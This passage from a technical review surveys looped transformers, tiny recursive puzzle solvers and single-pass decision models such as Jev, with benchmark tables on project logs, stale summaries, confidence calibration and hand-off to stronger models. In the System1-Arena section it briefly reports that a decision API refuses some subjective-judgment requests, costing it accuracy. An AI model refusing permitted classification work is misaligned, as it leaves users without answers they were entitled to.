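| DROP (reading and simple sums) | 38.6 | 22.2 | 57.4 | 60.6 | 58.6 |
| Predicting a program's output | 6.2 | 6.0 | 17.4 | 16.6 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K | 69.1 | 60.7 | 81.6 | 83.3 | 82.8 |

Looping clearly improves a model of a given size. But when the looped model and the larger ordinary model used the same amount of computing, the ordinary model matched or beat the looped one on all 12 tests, and it cost less to train. Its biggest leads were on knowledge and common sense, which fits the finding that loops don't store additional facts. Each model was trained only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

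In an earlier attempt with eight loops, performance barely improved after the fourth. The useful serial depth of these models therefore seems to be around 100 layers, a limit that comes from training and is well below the theoretical one.

Other 2026 results are mixed. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Loop the Loopies!* that their looped models beat ordinary transformers trained with the same amount of computation. Their models are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, so the result may not apply to the models above.

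Adding a loop to a trained model takes less compute than training a looped model from scratch, but the benefits are smaller. Sukthanker and Cameron (2026), in *There Is No Free Loop*, trained Qwen3.5 models to repeat a quarter of their layers and compared each with a copy that had the same training without the loop. All the models could write out their reasoning. Averaged over GSM8K and MATH-500, the loop raised the 0.8B model's score from 44.2% to 48.3%. The 4B model's score fell from 82.7% to 82.3% and the 9B model's from 86.5% to 85.9%, changes small enough to be noise.

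The larger models still had room to improve. With longer training, the 9B model beat the 4B one by more than 12 points on AIME, while adding a loop changed the 4B model's score by less than one point. Sukthanker and Cameron don't know why only the smallest model benefited. However, these loops were trained on at most half a billion tokens. Marchenko and colleagues trained a converted 1.7B model on 60 billion tokens and got gains of two to four points on mathematics.

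### What a loop costs in time

If a model has *N* layers and repeats *m* of them once, each token costs about

$$c = \frac{N + m}{N}$$

times as much. Repeating 8 of 32 layers gives 1.25, and Sukthanker and Cameron measured a slowdown of 1.2 to 1.3 times per token on a high-end graphics processor. Running the whole stack four times costs about four times as much. At that rate, a version of StartLux Instant with four loops would presumably take about 140 milliseconds per question instead of 35, still far less than StartLux Auto's 3 seconds.

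For fast decisions, it is often fairer to compare a looped model with a larger ordinary one. Marchenko and colleagues found that their model with three loops generated text at the same speed as the ordinary 3.9B model, so the only saving was 4.6 gigabytes of memory. Sukthanker and Cameron's ordinary 4B model was only 1.4 times slower per token than their looped 0.8B model and scored 83% against 48%. Looping therefore makes most sense on a phone or another device that can't hold the larger model.

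Some looped models save time by stopping early on easy inputs. Ouro has a small component, the exit gate, that estimates after each loop whether another is worthwhile. After this gate was trained further, the 1.4B model scored about 66% on MMLU with an average of 2.5 loops, close to its score with four.

### Sudoku, mazes and ARC-AGI

The most striking results come from networks with a few million parameters that solve puzzles but can't use language. They take a grid as input and fill in every cell at once. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) introduced the first, HRM, which has 27 million parameters in two four-layer modules. One module updates its state often and the other less often, an arrangement loosely based on the brain.

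Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, replaced both modules with a single two-layer network, the Tiny Recursive Model or TRM. It keeps the puzzle *x*, its current answer *y* and a working state *z*, and repeats

$$z \leftarrow f(x, y, z) \ \text{ six times}, \qquad y \leftarrow f(y, z) \ \text{ once}.$$

These seven updates pass through 14 layers. Three rounds of them make one improvement step of 42 layers, and the network takes up to 16 steps, or at most 672 layers in total. During training, the network has to predict the correct answer after every step, so it learns to improve a flawed solution.

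The Sudoku and maze networks each trained on only 1,000 puzzles, plus altered copies. The mazes measure 30 by 30 cells, and the shortest path through each is more than 110 steps. Each ARC-AGI puzzle shows two or three pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has two attempts to infer the rule linking the grids in each pair and apply it to a new grid.

| Network | Size | Hard Sudoku | Hard mazes | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
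|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, no loop | 27M | 0% | 0% | 21.0% | 0% |
| HRM | 27M | 55.0% | 74.5% | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| TRM with attention | 7M | 74.7% | 85.3% | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| TRM without attention | 5M or 19M | 87.4% | 0% | 29.6% | 2.4% |

The Sudoku and maze results are strong evidence that a network can solve puzzles with many dependent steps without writing the steps out. Cutting TRM's updates from six to two and its rounds from three to two lowered its Sudoku score from 87.4% to 73.7%. Going well beyond the standard setting didn't help. *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning* (2026) reports that both networks' answers to mazes change mostly in the early steps, while their Sudoku answers keep improving for longer.

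Depth may be only part of the explanation. TRM did worse with four layers than with two at a similar total depth. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that repeating a tiny network works partly because a tiny network can't memorize 1,000 examples as easily as a larger one, but has no theory to support this. The version without attention is the best at Sudoku but can't solve a single maze, so performance also depends heavily on how well the network suits the puzzle.

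The ARC-AGI scores are weaker evidence. Jolicoeur-Martineau cites an independent analysis by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, that found training with repeated improvement steps raised HRM's score from 19% to 39%. The model's two-speed design contributed little, since an ordinary network in its place reached 35.7%.

HRM and TRM also rely heavily on methods outside the loop. For each ARC puzzle, the software makes 1,000 variants by swapping colours and by turning, flipping or shifting the grids, then chooses the most common answer across all the variants. The networks also learn a separate set of numbers for each puzzle, so they have to train on the example pairs from the puzzles they will be tested on, and a new puzzle would require more training. A language model can instead read the examples in its prompt, and a decision model has to handle a new request in the same way.

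In 2025, these tiny networks beat several famous language models on ARC-AGI. TRM scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2, or about nine of the 120 test puzzles. But a system built on Grok-4, which Jolicoeur-Martineau lists at 1.7 trillion parameters, scored far higher, with 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2. GPT-6 Astra has since reached 55% on ARC-AGI-2 without a chain of thought.

Researchers still use all these puzzles to study looping. *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (2026) describes a network that repeats its layers far more often than TRM. The paper cites the ARC-AGI scores of DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 as evidence that language models struggle, but those models date from early 2025.

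### Written words or more computation?

Sudoku and the nested sums show that some hard tasks can be solved without writing out the reasoning. But the best direct test on a language model was much less encouraging. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) told Geiping and colleagues' 3.5B model to answer GSM8K problems immediately and varied the number of loops.

| Loops | Layers passed | Written steps | GSM8K |
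|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | no | 3.1% |
| 32 | 132 | no | 4.9% |
| 256 | 1,028 | no | 4.6% |
| 64 | 260 | yes | 24.9% or 38.1% |

The two figures in the last row come from a strict and a lenient way of finding the answer in the text. This comparison doesn't hold sequential computation equal, because the model runs all its loops again for every token it writes. A 50-token solution with 64 loops passes through about 13,000 layers. But when the model answered without writing out a solution, going from 132 layers to 1,028 didn't improve its score, so a shortage of layers can't explain the low score.

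Lu and colleagues also looked for signs of step-by-step work inside the loop. For sums such as 2 × 3 + 1, they tracked how highly the model ranked the intermediate result, 6, and the answer, 7. If the model worked in steps, 6 should have risen first. On 67 problems the model got right, the two rose together in the early loops, and the answer was usually ahead. Their method could miss a calculation that the model stores in a form these rankings don't show.

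Zhu and colleagues offer evidence that the loops in Ouro perform useful computation. When Ouro judged whether two questions meant the same thing, its answer after two loops matched its answer after four only 36.1% of the time. Random yes-or-no answers would match half the time, so this low rate suggests that the early loops tend to produce one particular answer regardless of the questions. The result shows that later loops change the answer, but not that they carry out the next step of an argument.

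The most likely reason for the difference between the puzzle and GSM8K results is training. The puzzle networks were trained to answer one kind of problem directly, and TRM was trained to improve its solution at every step. Geiping and colleagues' model learned mostly from ordinary text, where people write out their working, and it was never trained to do that working in its core. Deng and colleagues had to remove the written steps gradually to teach an ordinary model to do them internally, and a looped model may need similar training. Writing may also help because a written result stays in the input unchanged, while a looped model has to preserve it through every update of its state.

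Nobody in these studies trained a looped language model of a few billion parameters specifically to solve varied mathematics problems without writing out its reasoning, so we don't know how well such a model could do. So far, loops have helped most when the model also writes out its reasoning. Marchenko and colleagues' 1.4B model with four loops beat its counterpart without loops by 14 points on GSM8K, presumably with written solutions, and Ouro used chain of thought for all its best AIME scores.

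## Jev and its open copies on decisions that combine several facts

Much of the evidence so far comes from tasks that researchers built to have known steps, but the decisions people buy Jev for usually depend on facts scattered through a record, such as a customer's history or a page of policy. The most detailed study of how single-pass models handle such records is *What Can't Jev Decide?*, which tests Jev and 23 open configurations of similar models with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters. The paper concludes that Jev can't make decisions that a language model can make only by writing out intermediate steps. The results show clearly where small models fail, but not that answering in one pass is always the reason.

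According to *Typed Decision Models* (2026), TypeSafe calls Jev "neither small nor an LLM", so the results for small models come from open copies such as Kev, which has versions with 0.8, 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The study's Jev results are for version 1.13.0. TypeSafe AI later announced an improved version, 1.14.0, in its blog post *Jev*.

### Two questions about one log

The main test uses logs of people joining and leaving projects. A very short one might read:

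- Day 2: Mira joins Atlas.
- Day 3: Tom joins Comet.
- Day 5: Mira joins Beacon.
- Day 6: Tom leaves Comet.
- Day 8: Mira leaves Atlas.

An *event lookup* question asks what Mira did on a particular day. A *final state* question asks which projects Mira belongs to after the last entry, which here is only Beacon. The real logs have 1,000 to 20,000 tokens, with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 entries about the user in question mixed in with other users' entries. A program computes the correct answers. Every wrong option also appears somewhere in the log, so a model can't rule it out without reading. For each combination of log length and number of entries, the team wrote ten logs and presented the options in three different orders.

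Jev made no mistakes when finding information in inputs of up to 20,000 tokens. It answered every event lookup correctly. In separate tests, it found one user's access code among other users' records or in the middle of unrelated essays, and it picked the right code from as many as 64 candidates.

On final state questions, Jev began making mistakes once the user had two entries. With 16 entries, its accuracy averaged 61%, ranging from 53% to 80% depending on the length of the log. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so 61% is the score Jev would get by knowing about 48% of the answers and guessing the rest.

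In theory, this task is easy for a single pass. To decide whether Mira is still in Atlas, a model needs only her latest entry about Atlas, and it can check all the projects at the same time. Unlike the cup swaps, the updates don't have to go in sequence, so the ceiling of the task is 1, and too few layers can't be the basic problem.

### What goes wrong in the log

Changing the prompt didn't help. Jev's accuracy with 16 entries stayed between 54 and 64% whether the researchers told it to think step by step, explained how to go through the user's entries in order, or warned it about the mistake it tends to make.

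They then changed the log but kept the question and options the same. The table gives accuracy with 16 entries. Jev's results cover logs of up to 20,000 tokens, while Kev's cover only logs of up to 4,000.

| Log | Jev | Kev-27B | Kev-9B | Kev-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61% | 86% | 48% | 41% |
| Only the user's own entries | 100% | 100% | 50% | 67% |
| Newest entry first | 61% | 80% | 7% | 4% |
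| User's entries moved to the end | 64% | 100% | 44% | 29% |
| Moved to the end, with essays replacing other users' entries | 99% | 99% | 83% | 67% |

The last two rows show that Jev can combine 16 updates but makes errors when the log also contains similar records about other people. The logs in both rows are the same length, with the user's 16 entries together at the end. Jev scores 64% when other users' entries come before them and 99% when essay text does.

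Jev almost never attributes other people's projects to the user, though. Of its 145 wrong answers, only three confused one user with another, while 134 gave a set of projects that the same user had belonged to earlier. The similar records seem to make Jev overlook some of the user's later entries. *Unable to Forget* (2025) describes a different kind of interference, in which old values of an item make it harder for a language model to retrieve the latest one. Old values alone don't cause Jev's mistakes, because it answers perfectly when the log contains only the user's own entries, even though those include all the old values.

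Even with every other user's entries removed, Kev-4B gets only 67% right, or about 56% after allowing for guesses, so combining the updates is itself difficult at this size. On logs with the newest entry first, it gets 4%, which is far below chance and means that it consistently chooses the same kind of wrong answer. It probably reads the log from top to bottom as if the oldest entry came first, although the question explains the order.

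Kev-9B's results are harder to explain. Deleting the other users' entries barely helped it, while replacing them with essays raised its accuracy to 83%. If it could combine 16 updates with essays in between, it should also have been able to combine them with nothing in between. Each condition used only ten logs, so some of this may be chance.

The researchers write that nobody can pull one user's history out of a real log by hand. That's true of an email thread, but if each entry carries a user ID, a database query can do it in milliseconds, and a few more lines of code can work out the final state. The result therefore matters most for messy text that ordinary software can't filter.

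### Is the single pass to blame?

Comparing the models makes the researchers' general conclusion look too strong. These scores are for logs of up to 8,000 tokens, or up to 4,000 for Kev-4B and Kev-27B.

| Model | 1 entry | 2 or more entries | 16 entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 100% | 84% | 64% |
| OpenJev-27B | 100% | 95% | 93% |
| Kev-27B | 100% | 91% | 88% |
| Kev-9B | 100% | 70% | 54% |
| Kev-4B | 98% | 66% | 41% |
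| Decider-4B | 100% | 67% | 80% |
| Decider-2B | 95% | 69% | 95% |
| CLM-8B | 0% | 50% | 80% |
| Qwen3.8-27B with thinking | 100% | 96% | 100% |

With two or more entries, OpenJev-27B scores within a point of a model of the same size that writes out its reasoning. So one pass through a 27B model can do nearly all of this task, and Jev's difficulty with it is partly specific to Jev. Size clearly matters, as the six 27B configurations scored between 77 and 95% on these cases and the seven 4B configurations scored between 37 and 67%.

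Some of the small models' scores with 16 entries are misleading. CLM-8B scored 80%, but it performs at chance when it only has to find an access code, so its score can't come from reading the log. The researchers suspect that it is biased toward certain options. A bias toward long lists of projects could explain the score, because in 137 of Jev's 145 errors, the option Jev chose had fewer projects than the correct one. A model that always picked the longest list would do well with 16 entries and badly with one entry, as CLM-8B does. The same bias may have helped Decider-2B, which scored 95% with 16 entries but averaged only 69% across all logs with two or more.

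### Reading the facts and applying the rules

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, found a similar split between reading and combining in a different task. They generated 1,200 situations from a household game and a customer service policy. Each situation has a history that establishes eight yes-or-no facts, some of which change as it unfolds. The model also gets four numbered rules and a default action, and has to apply the first rule whose condition holds. Four of the facts matter to the rules, and the other four are distractors that each make some wrong action look sensible.

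When Li and colleagues asked Jev about the facts one at a time, it was almost always right. When given a plain list of the facts with no history, it chose the right action every time. But when it had to choose the action from the history, it was right only 79.1% of the time. In about half of its errors, Jev skipped a rule that applied and used a later one whose condition was also true. In most of the rest, it acted on a distractor.

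Removing the distractors raised Jev's accuracy by about eight points, far less than the corresponding change did in the project logs. Gathering the relevant facts in one place helped most. When Li and colleagues added Jev's earlier answers about the facts to the prompt, its accuracy rose to 96.8%. When ordinary code applied the rules to those answers, 99.6% of the actions were correct.

This approach helps a smaller model more. Qwen3.5-9B chose the right action 56% of the time from the history, 77% with its own answers added, and 96.5% with code applying the rules. Qwen3.5-9B and Kev-9B both made mistakes even when given only the list of facts, so models of this size have trouble both gathering the facts and applying the rules. However, code can apply the rules only if someone can write them down, which is rarely possible for a judgment such as whether a customer is about to leave.

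Here too, one single-pass model did well. Gemma-4-31B, Google's open model with 31 billion parameters, chose correctly from the history 99.1% of the time. GPT-6.1, which reasoned before answering, was correct 92.8% of the time, and most of its errors came from misreading facts.

### Summaries that are out of date

A developer might compute the user's current state in advance and add it to the log as a one-line summary, so that the model doesn't have to work it out. In *What Can't Jev Decide?*, Jev answered every final state question correctly when the summary was correct.

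Summaries go out of date in practice, so the researchers also tested summaries that left out the user's last update. When the outdated state was among the options, Jev chose it in 68% of cases with the shortest logs and 93% with the longest, even though the log included that update.

Trusting a summary can be reasonable, since somebody presumably added it for a purpose, so asking Jev directly whether the summary was correct was a more revealing test. Jev accepted 91% of the correct summaries but rejected only 62% of the stale ones. In logs of 16,000 to 20,000 tokens where the summary left out one of just two updates, it rejected between 0 and 7% of the summaries.

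Both rates matter because a model can reject every stale summary by rejecting all summaries. Qwen3.5-4B-Base rejected 98% of the stale summaries but accepted only 2% of the correct ones. Random guessing would average 50% across stale and correct summaries. On the shorter logs, Jev averaged 81% and no decision model exceeded 85%. The seven 4B configurations averaged between 49% and 63%, so the small models had almost no ability to check a summary. Qwen3.8-27B averaged 97% when it could write out its reasoning, but it still got only 83% of the final state questions right when the log contained a stale summary.

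A summary gives only a conclusion, and as He and colleagues point out, checking a bare conclusion is as hard as solving the problem.

### Real decisions, graded by thinking tokens

The researchers also collected 1,131 questions from existing sets. JevBench, a public benchmark for decision models, supplied 231 of them in three tiers of difficulty. PubMedQA (yes/no questions about medical research), Banking77 (sorting bank customers' messages into 77 categories) and HelpSteer2 (rating how helpful a reply is) supplied 300 each.

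To grade the questions, they ran Qwen3.8-27B on each one in a single pass and then ten times with thinking on. A question's demand is the median number of thinking tokens in the correct attempts. A question counts as "needing reasoning" if the model got it wrong in the single pass.

They left out HelpSteer2 because no model did clearly better on it than always giving the most common rating. They also left out 93 questions that Qwen3.8-27B got right in at most five of its ten attempts with thinking. Jev got 76 of these wrong, and on 68 of those it gave the same wrong answer as most of Qwen's attempts, which suggests that many of the official answers are mistaken. Of the remaining 738 questions, Qwen solved 646 in one pass and missed 92.

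Jev answered 97.5% of the 646 correctly and 73.9% of the 92. Kev-4B answered 91.2% of the 646 correctly and 53.3% of the 92. The 27B models in the comparison answered 62 to 70% of the 92 correctly, and the 4B and 9B models answered 53 to 60%.

### What "needs reasoning" measures

The way the researchers sorted the questions would produce a gap like this even if written reasoning made no difference. Qwen failed these 92 questions without written reasoning, so other models will probably do worse than usual on them too. Qwen solved them once it could write out its reasoning, which is some evidence that written steps matter, but the label covers two very different groups of questions.

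The study's scores by source show how many questions in each set Qwen missed in its single pass. The last three columns give accuracy.

| Source | Questions | Missed in one pass | Jev | Kev-4B | Qwen3.8-27B with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JevBench easy | 48 | 1 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| JevBench original | 72 | 4 | 98.6% | 93.1% | 99.7% |
| JevBench hard | 108 | 34 | 73.1% | 52.8% | 99.2% |
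| PubMedQA | 275 | 10 | 98.5% | 88.4% | 98.9% |
| Banking77 | 235 | 43 | 97.4% | 94.9% | 98.6% |

Nearly half of the questions that supposedly need reasoning come from Banking77, which is ordinary text classification. Qwen may have missed many of them because it didn't know how the bank separates similar categories, or because of how the researchers extracted its answer. On the full set of 300 Banking77 questions, it scored 67.7% in a single pass and 78.0% when it wrote a reply with thinking off. Turning thinking on barely raised the second score. Kev has an advantage here because its training data includes Banking77.

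The questions in JevBench's hard tier involve policies, dates and rules with several steps. The published error counts imply that Jev correctly answered 13 of the 34 hard-tier questions in the "needs reasoning" group, and 55 of the other 58. Its 73.9% on the whole group combines 38% on the hard-tier questions with 95% on the rest. Jev does poorly on questions that require several steps, but handles the rest of the group about as well as it handles questions outside it.

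The token counts support this and don't depend on Qwen's single-pass answers. Jev's accuracy fell from 99% on questions that took Qwen fewer than 250 thinking tokens to 50% on those that took more than 4,000. Qwen with thinking stayed above 94% throughout, but the researchers had removed the questions it usually got wrong, so it was bound to do well. Models also write more when a question is confusing, so the token count measures difficulty in general as well as the number of steps.

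Writing out a reply seems to raise the score more than turning on thinking mode does. On the hard tier, before any exclusions, Qwen3.8-27B scored 66.7% in one pass, 97.6% when it replied with thinking off, and 97.3% with thinking on. Replies with thinking off could still be up to 4,096 tokens long.

The lack of written reasoning explains only part of Kev-4B's errors. Kev-4B got 51 of the 108 hard questions wrong, and Qwen had answered at least 17 of those correctly in one pass. Training can make up some of the difference. JevK5-4B, trained on questions written by a reasoning model, scored about 74% on the full hard tier in both tested versions, slightly above Jev's 71%. A 4B model can therefore match Jev on the hardest questions in this collection, although Jev scored about six points higher across all the sources.

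### Starting from a model that can reason

If a small model has learned to reason in writing, some of that skill might carry over to its single-pass answers. To test this, the researchers trained Kev from two versions of the same Qwen3.5 model: the base version, which had learned only to predict text, and a version with further training that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They trained each combination three times, each time with a different random seed. The first two columns of scores are for the real questions, and the last is for the project logs.

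| Starting model | All real questions | "Needs reasoning" | Final state, 2 or more entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B base | 87.2% | 54% | 70% |
| 4B reasoning | 87.4% | 58% | 50% |
| 9B base | 90.1% | 60% | 76% |
| 9B reasoning | 90.1% | 59% | 71% |

The choice of starting model made no clear difference on real questions. The four-point gain at 4B amounts to about four questions, and scores varied by up to three points between seeds. The reasoning version did worse on the logs, both before and after decision training. When the researchers read the option letters straight from the plain models, before any decision training, the 4B base version scored 63% on the logs and the reasoning version scored 39%.

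This agrees with Rastogi's finding that training in written reasoning gave models no advantage on everyday judgments, and extends it to harder questions. The researchers' explanation is that a model uses what it has learned about reasoning only when it generates text. A reasoning model may still be useful for training a fast one, since Duan and colleagues got good results on some tasks by training models to match the conclusions they had reached by reasoning.

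The study leaves open whether a few internal steps before the answer would help. *LEV* (2026) reports an early result for decision models that repeat their layers. On JevBench's hard tier, a 2.6-billion-parameter model scored 39.6% with one loop through its layers. With four loops it scored 56.8%, slightly better than Kev-4B.

### Does the model know when it is wrong?

Mistakes matter less if the software can tell which answers to distrust. The obvious signal is the model's confidence, meaning the probability it gives to the option it chose. The usual measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones is called AUROC. Take one wrong answer and one right answer at random, with confidences $p_{\text{wrong}}$ and $p_{\text{right}}$. Then

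$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(p_{\text{wrong}} < p_{\text{right}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(p_{\text{wrong}} = p_{\text{right}}).$$

An AUROC of 1 means every right answer had higher confidence than every wrong one. At 0.5, confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, and below 0.5 the model tends to be more confident when it is wrong.

Jev's AUROC was 0.94 on the real questions and 0.83 on the final state questions. On the final state questions, its stated confidence was also within about three percentage points of its accuracy on average. So Jev's confidence is usually lower when it makes a mistake of its own.

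With a stale summary in the log, the AUROC fell to 0.53, so Jev's confidence gave almost no indication that it had copied an error from the summary. When the user had only two entries, the AUROC was 0.26, which means Jev was usually more confident when it followed the bad summary than when it resisted it. A likely reason is that the summary matches one option exactly, so a model that follows it assigns that option high confidence. Kev-4B showed the same difference on logs of up to 4,000 tokens, with an AUROC of 0.76 for its own errors and 0.29 after a stale summary.

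These errors are more dangerous in practice than they look from the numbers alone. A developer who checks Jev's calibration on clean data will find it good, but Jev will also report high confidence when an outdated cache or a faulty earlier step has led it to a wrong answer.

### Handing a question to a stronger model

A system can use the fast model's confidence to decide when to hand a question to a model that writes out its reasoning. It can also give the fast model an extra option for handing the question over. The researchers added "Cannot be determined reliably from the state; hand this question to a stronger model" to each list of options and told the models to choose it when unsure.

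Jev almost never handed off a question. It did so on 1.6% of the real questions and for only 3 of its 40 errors, and none of those 3 were on the hard tier. On the project logs it handed off 3 of its 145 errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports similar behaviour when Jev rated texts on a scale and could decline to answer. It declined 28 times in 3,414.

Jev can often pick the odd option out when it is correct. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) tested it on lists where "none of the above" was the only correct answer. Jev chose it 95 to 100% of the time when the wrong options were random. When they were more tempting, it did so 84% of the time on one set of questions and 37% on another. Jev can therefore often tell that no option fits the text, but deciding to hand a question off requires judging its own ability, which it seems to have learned little about.

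The researchers therefore tried to teach it to open models. They split the training questions in half, trained a model on one half and had it answer the other, then swapped the halves. They marked every question the model got wrong as one it couldn't learn. In the final training run, about half the questions included a hand-off option, which was the correct choice if the question was marked.

The table compares the trained option with a confidence threshold on the original model, set to hand off the same share of the real questions. The last two columns show accuracy on the questions the fast model kept.

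| Model | Questions handed off | Errors caught before training | Errors caught after | Accuracy on the rest, trained option | Accuracy on the rest, threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kev-0.8B | 32.8% | 15% | 58% | 86.5% | 91.8% |
| Kev-4B | 17.0% | 23% | 47% | 92.1% | 93.6% |
| Kev-9B | 14.6% | 22% | 44% | 93.8% | 95.1% |
| JevK5-4B | 9.9% | 22% | 35% | 91.5% | 93.2% |

Training roughly doubled the share of errors that the two larger Kev models handed off, but the simple threshold still worked better for every model. The probabilities already contained the information, but the models used it poorly when they had to choose the option themselves.

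A threshold needs labelled examples from the task, though. When the researchers set one using two of the question sources and applied it to the third, it handed off 9 to 32% of the questions for Kev-4B and Kev-9B, instead of the intended 15% or so. The worst case was JevK5-4B on PubMedQA, where the threshold was below 0.5. The favoured answer to a yes/no question always has a probability of at least 0.5, so the threshold handed off nothing. It caught 2% of the errors, while the trained option caught 71%. *JevCascade* (2026) gives another reason to test a threshold before relying on it. When Kev-0.8B passed its least confident answers to Kev-4B, its selection was no better than random on some sources.

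A good rule for when to reason in writing can help a small model a lot. In *ThinkJev* (2026), software decides for each question whether an open model should write out its reasoning before answering. Qwen3.5-4B got 211 of JevBench's 231 questions right this way, more than Jev did. The four models tested wrote out their reasoning on between a quarter and two-fifths of the questions.

No method in *What Can't Jev Decide?* caught many of the errors caused by stale summaries. On the project logs, hand-off training raised the share of their own errors that models handed off from 0–14% to 30–40%. For errors caused by a stale summary, the share rose from zero to 3–9%. The training had marked questions that were too hard for the model, but a question with a wrong summary can look very easy. Nobody in the study trained a model on examples of stale summaries, so a small model might still learn to catch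 some of them. Until someone shows that it can, it is safer to have code or a reasoning model check the summary before the fast model sees it.

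## Single-pass models inside software and agents

Developers usually give a decision model one small part of a job. In a TypeSafe example described in AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026), Jev estimates whether a customer is asking for a refund, and ordinary code then checks whether the customer is eligible and applies the refund limit. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites an analysis that found 2,170 public projects using Jev by late September 2026, within weeks of its release. It also cites a community index that tracks more than 170 decision models.

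*System1-Arena* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared ten decision models with 20 language models. Microsoft-Decision-1 is the most useful commercial product for judging small models, because its size is public. Microsoft trained it from Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters. It costs $0.042 per million input tokens, the same as Jev. OpenAI's Decisions API gives the same kind of access to GPT-6 Luna, a language model of undisclosed size, for $0.10. The open Decision 2.0 family has five models: Kai (0.6 billion parameters), Sol (2 billion), Nox (4 billion), Lux (9 billion) and Vega (27 billion).

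### The same questions for 30 models

System1-Arena contains 92,125 questions, such as whether a message is phishing or whether a patch fixes a bug, drawn from 268 public sources. Every model got the same text, questions and answer options, with a description of each option. The decision models returned their probabilities directly. For most of the open language models, Chen and colleagues read the probabilities of the option letters from one forward pass. The closed models wrote their probabilities as numbers, with reasoning switched off where possible and otherwise at its lowest setting.

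The benchmark grades the probabilities with the Brier score. For one question it is

$$B = \sum_k (p_k - t_k)^2,$$

where $p_k$ is the probability the model gives option *k*, and $t_k$ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. Suppose a model gives one of four options 0.7 and the others 0.1 each. If the favoured option is correct, the score is 0.12. If it's wrong, the score is 1.32. Spreading the probability evenly scores 0.75, and complete confidence in a wrong answer scores 2, the worst possible. A low score therefore takes both accuracy and honest doubt.

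These results cover the 78,362 questions that don't involve an agent. Costs are per 1,000 requests, and models without a price ran on the researchers' own hardware.

| Model | Size | Accuracy | Brier score | Median time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-2.0-Kai | 0.6B | 50.3% | 0.537 | 72 ms | – |
| Decision-2.0-Nox | 4B | 65.1% | 0.414 | 114 ms | – |
| Decision-2.0-Lux | 9B | 67.0% | 0.397 | 104 ms | – |
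| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 9B | 70.9% | 0.369 | 304 ms | $0.038 |
| Decision-2.0-Vega | 27B | 73.0% | 0.343 | 228 ms | – |
| Gemma-4-31B, one pass | 31B | 73.9% | 0.474 | 60 ms | – |
| Jev 1.13 | undisclosed | 72.6% | 0.349 | 321 ms | $0.052 |
| OpenAI Decisions API | undisclosed | 68.6% | 0.424 | 140 ms | $0.111 |
| GPT-6 Luna | undisclosed | 71.2% | 0.461 | 1,276 ms | $0.143 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, reasoning | undisclosed | 81.1% | 0.232 | 2,293 ms | $10.38 |

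The questions have between 2 and 255 options, so there is no single guessing baseline. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model with no extra training for decisions, provides a rough low score for comparison, at 39%.

Microsoft's 9B model comes within two points of Jev, so a small model can nearly match the best-known product on this kind of question. Training for decisions added 5.6 points to the score of plain Qwen3.5-9B, which was 65.3% when the researchers read its option letters. The same comparison for the 27B Vega shows a gain of 2.9 points.

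Gemma-4-31B, an ordinary language model, is slightly more accurate than any of the decision models and takes only 60 milliseconds. But it gives its chosen option a probability of at least 0.999 on 87% of the questions, so its probabilities are of little use to software that has to decide which answers to doubt.

The Decisions API scores 2.6 points lower than GPT-6 Luna, although both use the same underlying model. More than half of that gap comes from a small group of tasks that require subjective judgments, such as whether a remark is offensive. On these, the API's accuracy is 38% and Luna's is 69%. The API refuses some requests, and refusals earn no credit, so its lower accuracy here may be due more to its content filter than to answering in one pass.

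### Which subjects lose most

| Domain | Nox, 4B | Microsoft-Decision-1, 9B | Jev | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and moderation | 73.8% | 82.9% | 86.7% | 86.2% |
| Retrieval and ranking | 72.8% | 75.9% | 77.0% | 78.8% |
| Dialogue | 70.7% | 71.9% | 73.2% | 76.5% |
| Text classification | 67.3% | 72.9% | 73.0% | 79.7% |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 73.6% | 80.5% | 81.9% | 91.6% |
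| Code | 58.8% | 64.5% | 65.9% | 82.0% |
| Tables and logs | 69.4% | 78.9% | 78.7% | 95.2% |
| Forecasting | 40.1% | 40.7% | 44.1% | 61.6% |

Jev matches Opus 5.5 on safety and comes close on retrieval and dialogue. It trails by 16 to 18 points on code, on tables and logs, and on forecasting, such as predicting which of three fuels will rise most in price over 90 days.

The missing chain of thought explains only part of those three gaps. GPT-6 Sol, a larger OpenAI model run with its reasoning off, scored 74% on code, 88% on tables and logs, and 53% on forecasting. Those scores close about half of each gap without written reasoning, so much of Jev's shortfall probably comes from having less knowledge or being smaller.

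A University of Bonn study, *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026), examines easy decisions in more detail. The researchers sent Jev 346,009 requests from 37 datasets, which cost $9.15. They sent the same requests to Qwen3.8-27B and to Gemma-4-E4B, which has 8 billion parameters, and read each answer from one forward pass. Jev scored higher than Qwen on 27 datasets and higher than Gemma on all 37.

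The gap between Jev and the 8B Gemma model depends heavily on the task. When judging from a review whether the writer liked a film, Gemma was right 95.6% of the time and Jev 96.5%. When sorting requests into one of 150 categories or none of them, Gemma scored 68% and Jev 90%.

Deußer and colleagues also found that, oddly, Jev did better on the MMLU subjects that need calculation (94.3%) than on the others (91.3%), while both open models did clearly worse on the calculation subjects. Rearranging the options didn't change Jev's score, and removing the question lowered it almost to chance, so Jev hadn't simply learned which letter was right or how to pick the answer from the options alone. The most likely explanation still seems to be that it saw the questions and answers in training.

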